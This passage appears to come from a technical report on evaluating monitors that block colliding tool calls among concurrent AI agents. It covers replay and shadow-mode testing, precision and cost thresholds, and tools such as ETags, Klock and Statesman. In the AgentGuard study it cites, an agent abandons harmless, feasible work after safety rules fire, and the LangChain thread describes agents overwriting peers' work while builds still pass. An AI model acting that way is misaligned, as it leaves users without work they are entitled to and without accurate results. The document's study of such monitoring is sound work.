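The most direct way to find out is to restore the moment before the block and let the call run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do something similar with a single agent in a simulated shop back office. Their software returns the simulation to its state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action with a different one, and lets the same agent carry on from there five times. It also replays the original action five times, because an agent may succeed or fail on a second attempt for unrelated reasons. The score is the difference between the two success rates. For a blocked call, the equivalent is

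harm prevented = share of runs harmed with the call allowed − share harmed with the call blocked

If a peer's work suffers in four of five runs with the call allowed and in one of five with it blocked, allowing the call raises the estimated risk to that work by 60 percentage points. Five runs give only a rough estimate, since four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 38% to 96%.

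Replay requires an environment that the tester can restore exactly. Canale and Soulis rerun every recorded action and check that each result matches byte for byte, which isn't possible with a live cluster or a bank. With several agents, the tester also has to restore each agent's context, its pending calls and their timing, because a call that arrives two seconds later may no longer collide. Canale and Soulis kept only the 103 of 143 runs that usually ended the same way on replay. Runs with collisions that depend on timing often end differently, so a monitor test with the same filter would drop many real collisions.

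A tester can also run the monitor in *shadow mode*, where it records its decisions but blocks nothing, and then look at what the calls did. This exposes users to any harm the calls cause, and it can't show how agents would have reacted to a refusal. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, worked out how much such logs can establish about a *gate*, a rule that stops or refuses calls with a high risk score. The log matches what would have happened under the gate up to the first call that the gate would have stopped. If the gate would have ended the run there, the log also shows how much harm it would have prevented, but only if it records when the harm occurred. Without that timing, the upper limit on the harm remaining under the gate rose by up to 2.5 times in their tests.

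If the gate instead refuses the call and lets the agent try again, the log doesn't show what the agent would do next. Zhao and colleagues could not tell from a log of 7,200 runs whether either of two such gates was acceptable. They then reran only the blocked runs from saved states, which took half as many agent calls as live tests and led to the same decisions. Predictions were wrong when the test runs started in a clean workspace but live agents shared one, and when the prompt told the agent about the gate. Their experiments measured policy violations in a sandbox, not collisions, but collisions also typically involve a shared workspace and repeated attempts.

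Another method, which follows from the definition of a collision, is to let the call run and compare the final state with the result of running the agents one at a time in every order. Two agents have 2 orders, five have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million, so a large test can only sample them. Agents also give different answers on different runs, so even a harmless run may not match exactly. Lyu and colleagues avoided both problems by using two agents and writing rules by hand for what counts as an acceptable final state. The result then depends on those rules, and it doesn't show which call caused a collision. A system that was wrong for ten minutes and then recovered would also pass.

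A script can check whether a peer's task failed by testing it directly, as Xie and colleagues did with their health checks. The tester also has to run the peer's task without the other agent, to see whether it would have failed anyway. A health check detects only the kinds of damage it was written to test for. For example, the canary on the bad image was running zero copies, so a check for failing programs would have found no problem.

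People or language models can also read the record and judge whether a call would have done harm. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows that such labels can be wrong even when the people assigning them agree closely. Three people marked 100 agent runs as correct or incorrect, with a kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A program also checked 85 of the runs by recalculating what the tools should have returned, and its verdicts differed from the human majority on 18 of them. The recalculated results supported the program in 16 of these and the people in none. The people had seen only a description of each task, not the correct answer. Language models given the same descriptions reached kappas of 0.21 to 0.72 against the human majority, depending on the model and the prompt.

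Anyone labelling collisions needs both agents' calls, the versions they read and the final state. Leaving out unclear cases makes labels look more reliable than they are. In *S-Bus*, a model and a person judged whether agents had really used a document. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.93 on 93 clear cases but 0.69 on all 400.

Searching transcripts for error messages takes less work but provides even weaker evidence. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents managing changing workloads, found text suggesting competition for file locks in 29 of 390 trials and for network ports in 12. It gives no conflict rate because a match could be a damaging conflict, one the system recovered from, or just words in the agent's reasoning.

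### Overlaps, collisions and final outcomes

A monitor can detect every overlap and still do no good, so a test needs three separate scores.

| Score | What counts as success | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap detection | Flagging calls that share a resource when at least one changes it | A complete record of reads and changes |
| Collision detection | Flagging only the overlaps that would do harm | Replay, one-at-a-time runs or a check on the peer's task |
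| Final outcome | More completed tasks and less damage than without the monitor | Whole runs with and without the monitor |

In ordinary software, too, overlapping operations are often harmless. A *data race* occurs when two threads of a program use the same memory without coordination and at least one changes it. *Data Races vs. Data Race Bugs* cites a finding that 76–90% of the true races that detectors report are harmless. At that rate, a detector that reported only true races would have 100% precision for races but 10–24% for harmful races.

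The *S-Bus* experiments show that detecting conflicts does not necessarily improve the final work. When each agent had its own document, the work was coherent in all 600 runs, whether or not the server rejected stale saves. When all the agents wrote to one document, rejecting stale saves increased contradictions. On the data-pipeline workload, nobody measured whether designs based on stale reads were worse.

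### Counting calls, pairs or runs

Precision and recall are better measured per call than per pair of calls, because the monitor makes one decision per call. Pairs are a natural unit because a collision involves two agents' calls, but counting them can make false blocks look rare. For example, 20 agents with one call each form 190 pairs, nearly all of them harmless. If the monitor wrongly flags two of those pairs and stops one call in each, its false-positive rate is about 1% by pair but 10% by call.

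Users care more about whole runs than individual calls. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1.2% of harmless calls, a run with 50 harmless calls has a 45% chance of at least one false block. Task success should also be measured per run, since an agent may recover from one refusal but give up after three.

Repeated attempts distort precision when it is calculated from counts of blocked calls. Suppose a monitor blocks ten colliding calls and ten harmless ones, for a precision of 50%. If the agents send each colliding call four more times but try a different call after each false block, the log contains 50 correct blocks and 10 false ones, and precision appears to be 83%. If they instead send only the harmless calls four more times each, it appears to be 17%.

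In the contention test that compared the *S-Bus* server with two databases, 427,308 of 472,750 save attempts met a conflict, which is about nine rejections for every save that could have gone through. A tester should therefore treat repeated attempts at the same change as one incident and report the number of attempts as overhead. If the agent revises its call after reading the new state, that is a new decision. Tests also need a retry limit. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, gives the agent a fixed retry budget, and Lyu and colleagues counted five aborts in a row as a failed run.

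### Why rare collisions lower precision

Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls would collide. The monitor has a recall of 90% and wrongly blocks 1.2% of harmless calls, the rate measured for AEGIS's attack rules. The other figures are invented. It blocks 90 collisions and 0.012 × 9,900 ≈ 119 harmless calls, so its precision is

90 / (90 + 119) ≈ 43%

More than half of its blocks are false, even though it makes the right decision on almost 99% of calls. In general, if *b* is the share of calls that would collide, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate,

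precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The next table applies this to the same monitor at different collision rates.

| Collisions per 10,000 calls | Collisions blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 120 | 7% |
| 100 | 90 | 119 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 108 | 89% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 60 | 99% |

A monitor would therefore score 99% precision on a benchmark where half the calls collide, even though its blocks might be mostly false in everyday use. Khan also found that the rate of stale reads depends mostly on how a system is built, so one system's collision rate doesn't apply to another.

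Recall and the false-positive rate are more useful to report than precision alone, because an operator can combine them with the local collision rate to calculate local precision. The false-positive rate can also change, since a monitor is more likely to stop harmless calls when many of them overlap.

### What a false block costs

A false block can waste time, tokens and a person's attention. In Lyu and colleagues' canary run under two-phase locking, agent B was idle for about 21 seconds and lost its earlier work. The waits, restarts and deadlocks in their tests came from real conflicts, but an agent loses the same time and tokens when a block is unnecessary.

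An agent may also abandon work it could have finished. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned safety rules on a coding agent, and three reviewers classified the rules' effect on each of 300 runs, with a kappa of 0.81. In 55 runs, the agent left harmless, feasible work undone after a rule was triggered. The average number of tool calls rose by only 4%, so counting only extra calls would have missed most of this unfinished work.

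Agents can cause false blocks by keeping reservations they no longer need, because the monitor may stop harmless calls until those reservations expire. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that use computers, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of closing actions, often because they did not release shared locks or hand over tasks.

To compare false blocks with misses, an operator has to put these costs into one unit, such as minutes:

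C_false = waiting + repeated work + (chance of deadlock × time to resolve it) + (chance of asking a person × time for an answer)

The operator can convert token charges and abandoned tasks into minutes and add them. Human attention can easily make up most of the total. If every false block adds one extra step of about 5 seconds, and one in ten also waits 19 minutes for a person, the average delay per false block is about 2 minutes.

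### When a call is worth blocking

Let *p* be the probability that a call would collide. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the block is a mistake only if the call was harmless. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of an undetected collision. Blocking is better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

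If a false block wastes 2 minutes and a miss loses 120, the threshold is 2/122, or about 1.6%, so the monitor should block even a call that is 97% likely to be harmless. The earlier rule for a judge that times out, p × H < D, counts the delay even when the block is correct, but its threshold here is almost the same (1.7%).

The threshold applies to each call, whereas precision is an average over all the blocked calls. The example monitor's precision of 43% is far above the 1.6% threshold, which suggests that it should block more calls. Suppose another 200 calls look slightly suspicious and contain 8 of the 10 collisions the monitor misses. Blocking them would save 960 minutes and waste 384. If the same 8 collisions were spread among 1,000 calls, blocking them all would save 960 minutes but waste 1,984.

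The threshold works only if the monitor's probabilities are accurate at the collision rate of the system it monitors. A classifier trained on data where half the calls collide might give a call a score of 50%, which means the call is no more suspicious than average. In a system where only 1% of calls collide, that same call has a 1% chance of colliding, so the monitor should let it run.

The costs depend on the type of action, so one threshold won't suit every call.

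| Action | C_false | C_miss | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | 2 min | 120 min | 1.6% |
| Canary image that an agent corrects after a notice | 5.2 s | 6.4 s | 45% |
| Payment that takes 100 hours to put right | 2 min | 6,000 min | 0.03% |

For an action that cannot be repaired, C_miss has no clear upper limit and the threshold approaches zero. The monitor should then hold every such call that overlaps with another agent's action, which is practical only if these calls are rare or the holds are short.

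Delaying a call changes the calculation because the agent waits whether or not the collision is real. If the wait costs *w* and prevents a real collision with probability *q*, delaying is worthwhile when

p > w / (q × C_miss)

If a 10-second wait always prevents the conflict and a missed conflict wastes 120 minutes, the threshold is 0.14%. With a 30-minute wait, it is 25%. In the retail example, making agent B wait until the cancellation finishes would not prevent the conflict by itself, because the outdated address change would still run afterwards. The wait helps only if the monitor then checks B's read again.

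### Comparison with random blocking

Any monitor that stops enough calls will reduce harm, even if it chooses them at random. Gurram demonstrates this with a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when a run looks suspicious, for example after a second tool error or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the share of 600 tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But the monitor had withheld 33.5% of the answers. Withholding that many at random would have left

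0.665 × 55.8% = 37.1%

of tasks with a wrong answer. About 19 of the 23 points of improvement therefore came from giving fewer answers, and only about 4 from choosing which ones to withhold.

Even those 4 points depended on poor labels, which counted an answer as correct if it shared certain words with a description of the task. Gurram rechecked 475 of the tasks with the program that recalculates tool results. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of them, and the agent without a monitor got 100 of those 186 wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. Some of that difference may be chance, because two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of labels, but the recheck did not show that the monitor was better than random withholding.

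The same comparison works for collisions. The table shows the time lost under each policy in the invented example with 10,000 calls, assuming each false block wastes 2 minutes and each miss wastes 120.

| Policy | Collisions blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Block 209 calls at random | 2 | 207 | about 12,160 |
| The monitor in the example | 90 | 119 | about 1,440 |
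| Block every call | 100 | 9,900 | 19,800 |

Random blocking is worse than no monitor here because a random call has a 1% chance of colliding, which is below the 1.6% threshold. A stricter baseline is to block calls at random from only those that overlap. If 500 calls overlapped, including all 100 collisions, this baseline would have a precision of 20%. A classifier or LLM judge has to be more precise than that to justify its delay.

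### When a test finds no failures

If a monitor has a true miss rate of *m*, the chance that it passes *n* independent collision tests without a miss is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives an upper limit of about

3 / n

*S-Bus* reports no corrupted data in 9,304 deliberate attempts to cause a conflict, so the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the corruption rate at 3/9,304, or 0.032%. With the check turned off, 56–62% of such attempts corrupted data, which shows that they were a real test. A two-sided 95% interval gives a slightly higher limit of about 3.7/n, where n is the number of trials. The earlier figure of 0.74% comes from applying this limit to Atomix's 500 trials, none of which produced an invalid message.

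The rule assumes the trials are independent. *S-Bus* also applies it to the 427,308 conflicts in its contention test and gets a limit of 7 in a million, but many of those conflicts were repeated attempts to save the same change. If 10,000 attempts come from 50 runs, and a fault would affect every attempt in a run, there are effectively 50 trials and the limit is 6%. Gurram allows for this grouping by resampling whole tasks when calculating intervals.

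Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of collisions takes about 300 independent collisions without a miss. If 1% of ordinary calls collide, collecting that many takes about 30,000 calls. Misses are also hard to find because they are among the calls the monitor allowed. In the example, the 9,791 allowed calls include 10 collisions, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 0.5 collisions on average. It is more efficient to check every allowed call that overlaps with another, then a small random sample of the rest in case the footprints are incomplete.

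### A sound test

A good test of a monitor would have these features:

- **Ordinary work as well as constructed conflicts.** Ordinary work shows how often calls collide and how often the monitor stops harmless ones. Constructed conflicts supply enough collisions to measure recall, and each should have a harmless version that looks almost the same.
- **Tools that the developers have not seen.** Otherwise the test measures footprints and naming rules that the team has already corrected for those tools.
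- **Different numbers of agents.** In *S-Bus*, the conflict rate on a shared document rose from 0.68 with 4 agents to 0.87 with 32, then fell to 0.75 with 64 because the server's own queue spaced out the attempts. For 95% of saves to succeed, agents needed a limit of 8 retries with 4 agents and 28 with 32.
- **The same agents in harmful and harmless runs.** In *ReplayRCA*, one model produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the 62 failures, so a monitor could have done well just by recognising that model's style.
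- **Live decisions.** GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models in *ReplayRCA* at diagnosing a failed run afterwards, but it was the weakest of five at stepping in before a failure.
- **Simple alternatives for comparison.** These should include no monitor, agents running one at a time, a rule that compares files, and random blocking at the same rate.

The tester should choose the threshold before seeing the results and calculate confidence intervals by run. The report should give misses, false blocks and task success for each number of agents, along with token use, abandoned tasks, and the typical and longest delays. It should also explain how the tester decided whether each blocked call was harmful. Where possible, the tester should replay a random sample of blocked calls to check the labels on the rest.

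## Reports and safeguards from deployed systems

Logs of ordinary multi-agent work are scarce, so most evidence from everyday use comes from developers who reported problems. Their reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often.

### Three accounts from developers

*I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* (July 2026) describes a collision in Git's staging area, the list of changes that will go into the next commit. Everyone working in the same copy of a repository shares that list. The author had just told a new agent to check it before committing, because other agents might be using it. Two other agents had already staged some deletions and were still working on the related edits. The author then added two files to the list and committed without checking it. Git commits everything on the list, so the commit also included 32 files that belonged to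 the other agents.

Nothing was lost, because the replacements already contained the deleted files' content. If a replacement had been unfinished, the commit would have recorded the deletion too early. The author blames the skipped check on how harmless the change felt, and concludes that the check has to run every time.

Even that check would have left a short gap in which another agent could stage a file. Naming the two files in the commit command would have closed the gap, since Git then commits only those files. Separate working copies would also have worked, because each has its own staging area. A monitor would have needed to account for how Git behaves, because a plain commit command contains no file names and commits everything in the staging area.

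The second account comes from a LangChain forum thread, *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?* A developer described agents that read the same repository files or task list, made reasonable changes and overwrote each other's work. The software still built without errors, and the developer noticed the problem only when part of a feature was missing from the running application. The developer found the cause by comparing what each agent said it had finished with what was left in the repository.

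The developer then ran five Claude Code agents at once on a project built with the web framework Express.js. About 24% of the intended changes disappeared, including all of one agent's login routes, and the build still passed. That figure comes from one run, and the developer is building Klock, a tool meant to prevent such losses.

Someone in the thread who appears to be a LangGraph developer replied that LangGraph merges parallel updates to its own state with a reducer function. For files and databases outside that state, the same person suggested accepting a write only if the agent has read the item since it was last edited, a check that would have stopped the overwrites.

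It would also have prevented the incident that led to Agent Fridge, another coordination tool. One agent read a file, worked for ten minutes and saved its own version, which erased everything another agent had written there in the meantime. Someone had to reconstruct about 128 lines by hand.

### One stale update through If-Match

Conditional requests are part of HTTP, the protocol that web services use. A server can label each version of an item with an *ETag*, a short string that changes when the item does. When a program sends a request to change the item, it can use the `If-Match` header to send back the ETag it read. If the current ETag is different, the server replies with code 412, "Precondition Failed", and doesn't change the item.

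tianpan.co's *The Dual-Writer Race* describes how this would work when an agent and its user edit the same calendar event. The times and ETags below are invented.

| Time | Request | Server's reply | Meeting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent reads the meeting | Tuesday 10:00, ETag "a1" | Tuesday 10:00 |
| 20 s | The user moves it | Accepted, new ETag "b2" | Tuesday 11:00 |
| 45 s | The agent moves it to Thursday 15:00, with `If-Match: "a1"` | 412 | Tuesday 11:00 |
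| 46 s | The agent reads the meeting again | Tuesday 11:00, ETag "b2" | Tuesday 11:00 |

The agent can now ask whether the user still wants the meeting on Thursday. Without the header, the request at 45 seconds would have erased the user's change and returned a success message. The server detects the stale write without any agent-specific logic.

Google Calendar supports this check, but according to an article on tianpan.co, hardly any agent tools use it. A typical tool gives the model the event's title, times and guests but discards the ETag, so the later update carries no condition. The article recommends that every read return the ETag and that every write tool require it. It also warns against automatic retries, because a tool that fetches the new ETag and resends the same change would overwrite the user's edit.

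But the check doesn't cover anything else the agent has read. Suppose the agent chose Thursday because a meeting room was free, and someone else books that room at 30 seconds. If the user hasn't touched the meeting, its ETag is still "a1", so the server accepts the move and the meeting has no room. The check also doesn't cover new items, because they have no earlier version to compare. Two agents can each book the same slot unless the booking service forbids it.

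An ETag for the whole event can also cause a false block, for instance if the user has only added a note.

### Kubernetes and Terraform

Kubernetes gives every object a *resource version*. If an update includes an outdated version, the cluster rejects it with code 409, "Conflict". This check would not have prevented the canary failure, because agent B's deployment had no earlier version and nobody else had changed the three deployments that agent A repaired.

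Kubernetes can also send each change to an outside service for approval before saving it, through an *admission webhook*. This is a natural place for a monitor because it covers changes to the cluster's objects by people and scripts as well as agents. But reads don't pass through admission webhooks. In the canary example, a monitor there would have received B's new deployment and A's repair, but neither of the reads that made them conflict. To see those reads, it would need a second source, such as a log of the agents' tool calls.

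The operator sets how long Kubernetes waits for the webhook, from 1 to 30 seconds, with a default of 10. If no answer arrives, the failure policy either rejects the change (`Fail`) or lets it through (`Ignore`). An LLM judge that takes one to three seconds fits within these limits. The webhook can't hold a call for several minutes until another agent finishes, so it would have to refuse the call and leave the agent to try again.

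Terraform, a program that sets up servers and other infrastructure from written descriptions, records everything it manages in a *state file*. If the storage system supports locking, Terraform locks this file during any operation that might write to it. A second run then either fails immediately or waits for a period the operator has set.

An agent may also save a plan, release the lock and apply the plan later. Terraform will not apply a saved plan if the state file has changed since the agent made the plan.

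One lock covers the whole state file, so unrelated changes to the same file have to queue. It doesn't cover changes made through a cloud provider's website or another state file. The lock often has no expiry time, so a person may have to remove it after a crash.

### Hooks and hints

Coding products mostly keep agents apart by giving them separate working copies or different files. Separate copies improved results in some of the experiments described earlier, but they postpone conflicts until the merge and can't isolate a live database.

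Some products also let developers add their own checks. Claude Code, for example, can run a developer's command, called a *hook*, before a tool call, and the hook can refuse the call. A monitor can use a hook to check for conflicts before a call executes, but the developer has to supply the shared record of what other agents are doing.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's developer attach hints about its behaviour. `readOnlyHint` means the tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` means it may delete or overwrite things rather than only add them. By default, MCP treats a tool without hints as potentially destructive. A monitor could use these hints to decide which calls need a reservation. But the hints don't identify the resource a call would affect, and MCP's specification warns against relying on hints from untrusted servers.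 If a destructive tool were falsely labelled read-only, the monitor would let its calls through without a reservation.

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes another obstacle for a monitor. A team of agents may reach the same GitHub repository through a browser, a terminal and an MCP server. Switching branches in the browser doesn't switch them in the terminal, so agents can make different assumptions about the current state. The monitor has to recognise when all three routes lead to the same resource and when they don't, as with the current branch.

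The other obstacle is unreliable error reporting. Microsoft tested tools from 1,470 MCP servers and collected 5,983 results that carried no error flag. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of them (59%) as describing errors. The rate may be lower in ordinary use, because these were automated test calls and many popular servers require a login. Still, a monitor that relied on the flag could record changes that never happened and wrongly block later calls as a result.

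### Klock and other tools for claiming files

Several small tools let coding agents reserve files before editing them. With Klock, a developer wraps the editing tool so that each call identifies the agent, the file and the kind of access. Klock then grants a lease on the file unless another agent holds a conflicting one.

According to Klock, plain locks leave agents in deadlock or waste tokens on repeated attempts. Klock's *Wait-Die Scheduling* describes an alternative from distributed databases that gives priority to the agent whose session started first. Under the standard *wait-die* rule, an older agent waits if a younger one holds the file it wants, while a younger agent that wants a file held by an older one is refused and has to start again later. This prevents deadlock, because a circle of waiting agents would need at least one of them to wait for an older agent. The refused agent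 still has to repeat some work, which takes more time and money for a language model than for a database.

If the lease lasts only while the editing tool runs, it has the same weakness as per-call locks, which prevented almost no violations in Atomix's contention test. Klock's Python package lets a developer put both the read and the write under one lock, but other agents then have to wait while the first agent's model generates the write.

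Klock's *The multi agent bug that looks like success* describes the open-source version as deliberately narrow, not a universal enforcement layer. In the forum thread, the developer adds that it works only for agents that call Klock before changing a file.

Two similar tools, Swarlo and dibs, can check claims when an agent commits. Swarlo blocks a commit that contains a file another agent has claimed. It would have stopped the July commit if the two agents had claimed the files they were deleting. But a check at commit time would not have saved the 128 lines lost in the Agent Fridge incident, because an agent can overwrite a file in a shared folder long before anyone commits. dibs can also enforce claims inside Claude Code.

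Claims in these tools last much longer than the 60 seconds in the earlier retail example. They expire after 30 minutes by default in dibs and after 30 idle minutes in Swarlo, so a crashed agent could block its files for half an hour. If Swarlo's server is unreachable, the tool prints a warning and allows the commit.

### The gap in OWASP's standard

Security checklists matter because developers who don't expect these conflicts won't look for such tools. In April 2026, *TOCTOU Race Conditions in Multi-Agent Systems* reported a gap in the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a list of testable requirements from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. TOCTOU ("time of check, time of use") is a fault in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts. The standard covered this fault between approval and execution within one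 agent's workflow, but not between two agents that share data.

The post illustrates the gap with an invented case. A refund agent reads an account at 0 milliseconds. At 80 milliseconds, a fraud agent flags the account and begins to freeze it. The refund agent pays out $4,800 at 150 milliseconds, and the freeze takes effect at 200. The account ends up frozen, which looks correct, but the money has already been paid out.

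The post recommends transactions, version checks or similar methods. A version check would not have stopped this payout, because the account had not yet changed when the refund agent wrote to it. The check would have rejected the freeze, and the fraud agent would have had to retry it. The run is also serializable, since a refund followed by a freeze gives the same result. To stop the payout, the monitor would have needed the account to be reserved for the fraud agent from 80 milliseconds, when the freeze had started but had not yet changed the account.

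According to the post, OWASP accepted a new requirement for concurrent agents. By August 2026, OWASP had released version 1.0 of the standard, with a chapter on agents, and was preparing version 1.01. Beard's summary, *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, lists the chapter's main subjects, including human approval, agent identity and kill switches, but doesn't mention concurrency. A short summary of a standard with 191 requirements could easily omit one, so whether version 1.0 includes the new requirement is unconfirmed.

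OWASP's older standard for ordinary applications already required high-value operations to resist this kind of fault, though only at its strictest level. A team that followed both standards at that level would have had some warning.

### An earlier system for independent controllers

Long before language-model agents, Microsoft had to coordinate independent programs that upgraded switches, worked around faulty links and directed traffic in its data centres. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a case where one program tries to shut down a switch to upgrade it while another tries to shut down a neighbouring switch that is corrupting data. Either shutdown is safe alone, but together they would cut off a group of servers. Comparing the programs' writes would not reveal the conflict, because they change different switches.

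Microsoft's solution, Statesman, doesn't let programs change the network directly. Each program reads the current state and submits a proposal, which Statesman checks in three steps:

1. It removes any part of the proposal that has become impossible since the program read the network, for example because a link has gone down.
2. It compares the rest with proposals it has already accepted, using a map of how settings depend on one another. A program can't route traffic through a switch that another program is about to upgrade, for instance, even though the two proposals change different settings.
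3. It works out what the network would look like afterwards and tests the result against fixed rules. All the switches that connect racks of servers must still be able to reach one another and the edge of the network, and 99% of the pairs within a data centre must keep at least half of their normal capacity.

If Statesman rejects a proposal, it gives the program the reason. A separate component applies the accepted changes.

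The third step would stop the second shutdown without needing a record of what either program had read. This is useful for agents because their reads are often hard to reconstruct, but it works only where someone can write down what must always be true. It wouldn't catch a flight booked for the wrong date unless a rule linked bookings to itineraries.

At the time of Sun and colleagues' paper, Statesman had run in ten data centres for several months and managed more than 1.5 million settings. Two programs were using it in production, and a third was in testing. Checks took less than 10 seconds even in the largest data centre, which had 394,000 settings. Ten seconds is short for a firmware upgrade scheduled over hours, but it is about twice as long as the 5.2-second agent step measured in *Held While Waiting*.

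Statesman's way of settling direct conflicts is also less suitable for agents. For the network between data centres, it used locks with two levels of priority. Within data centres, it accepted the newer proposal, because two programs rarely tried to change the same setting. Accepting the newer version is how coding agents lose each other's work when they share a file. Statesman's control over access would be more useful to them, because programs could change a switch only through Statesman, whereas an agent can bypass Klock by writing to the file directly.
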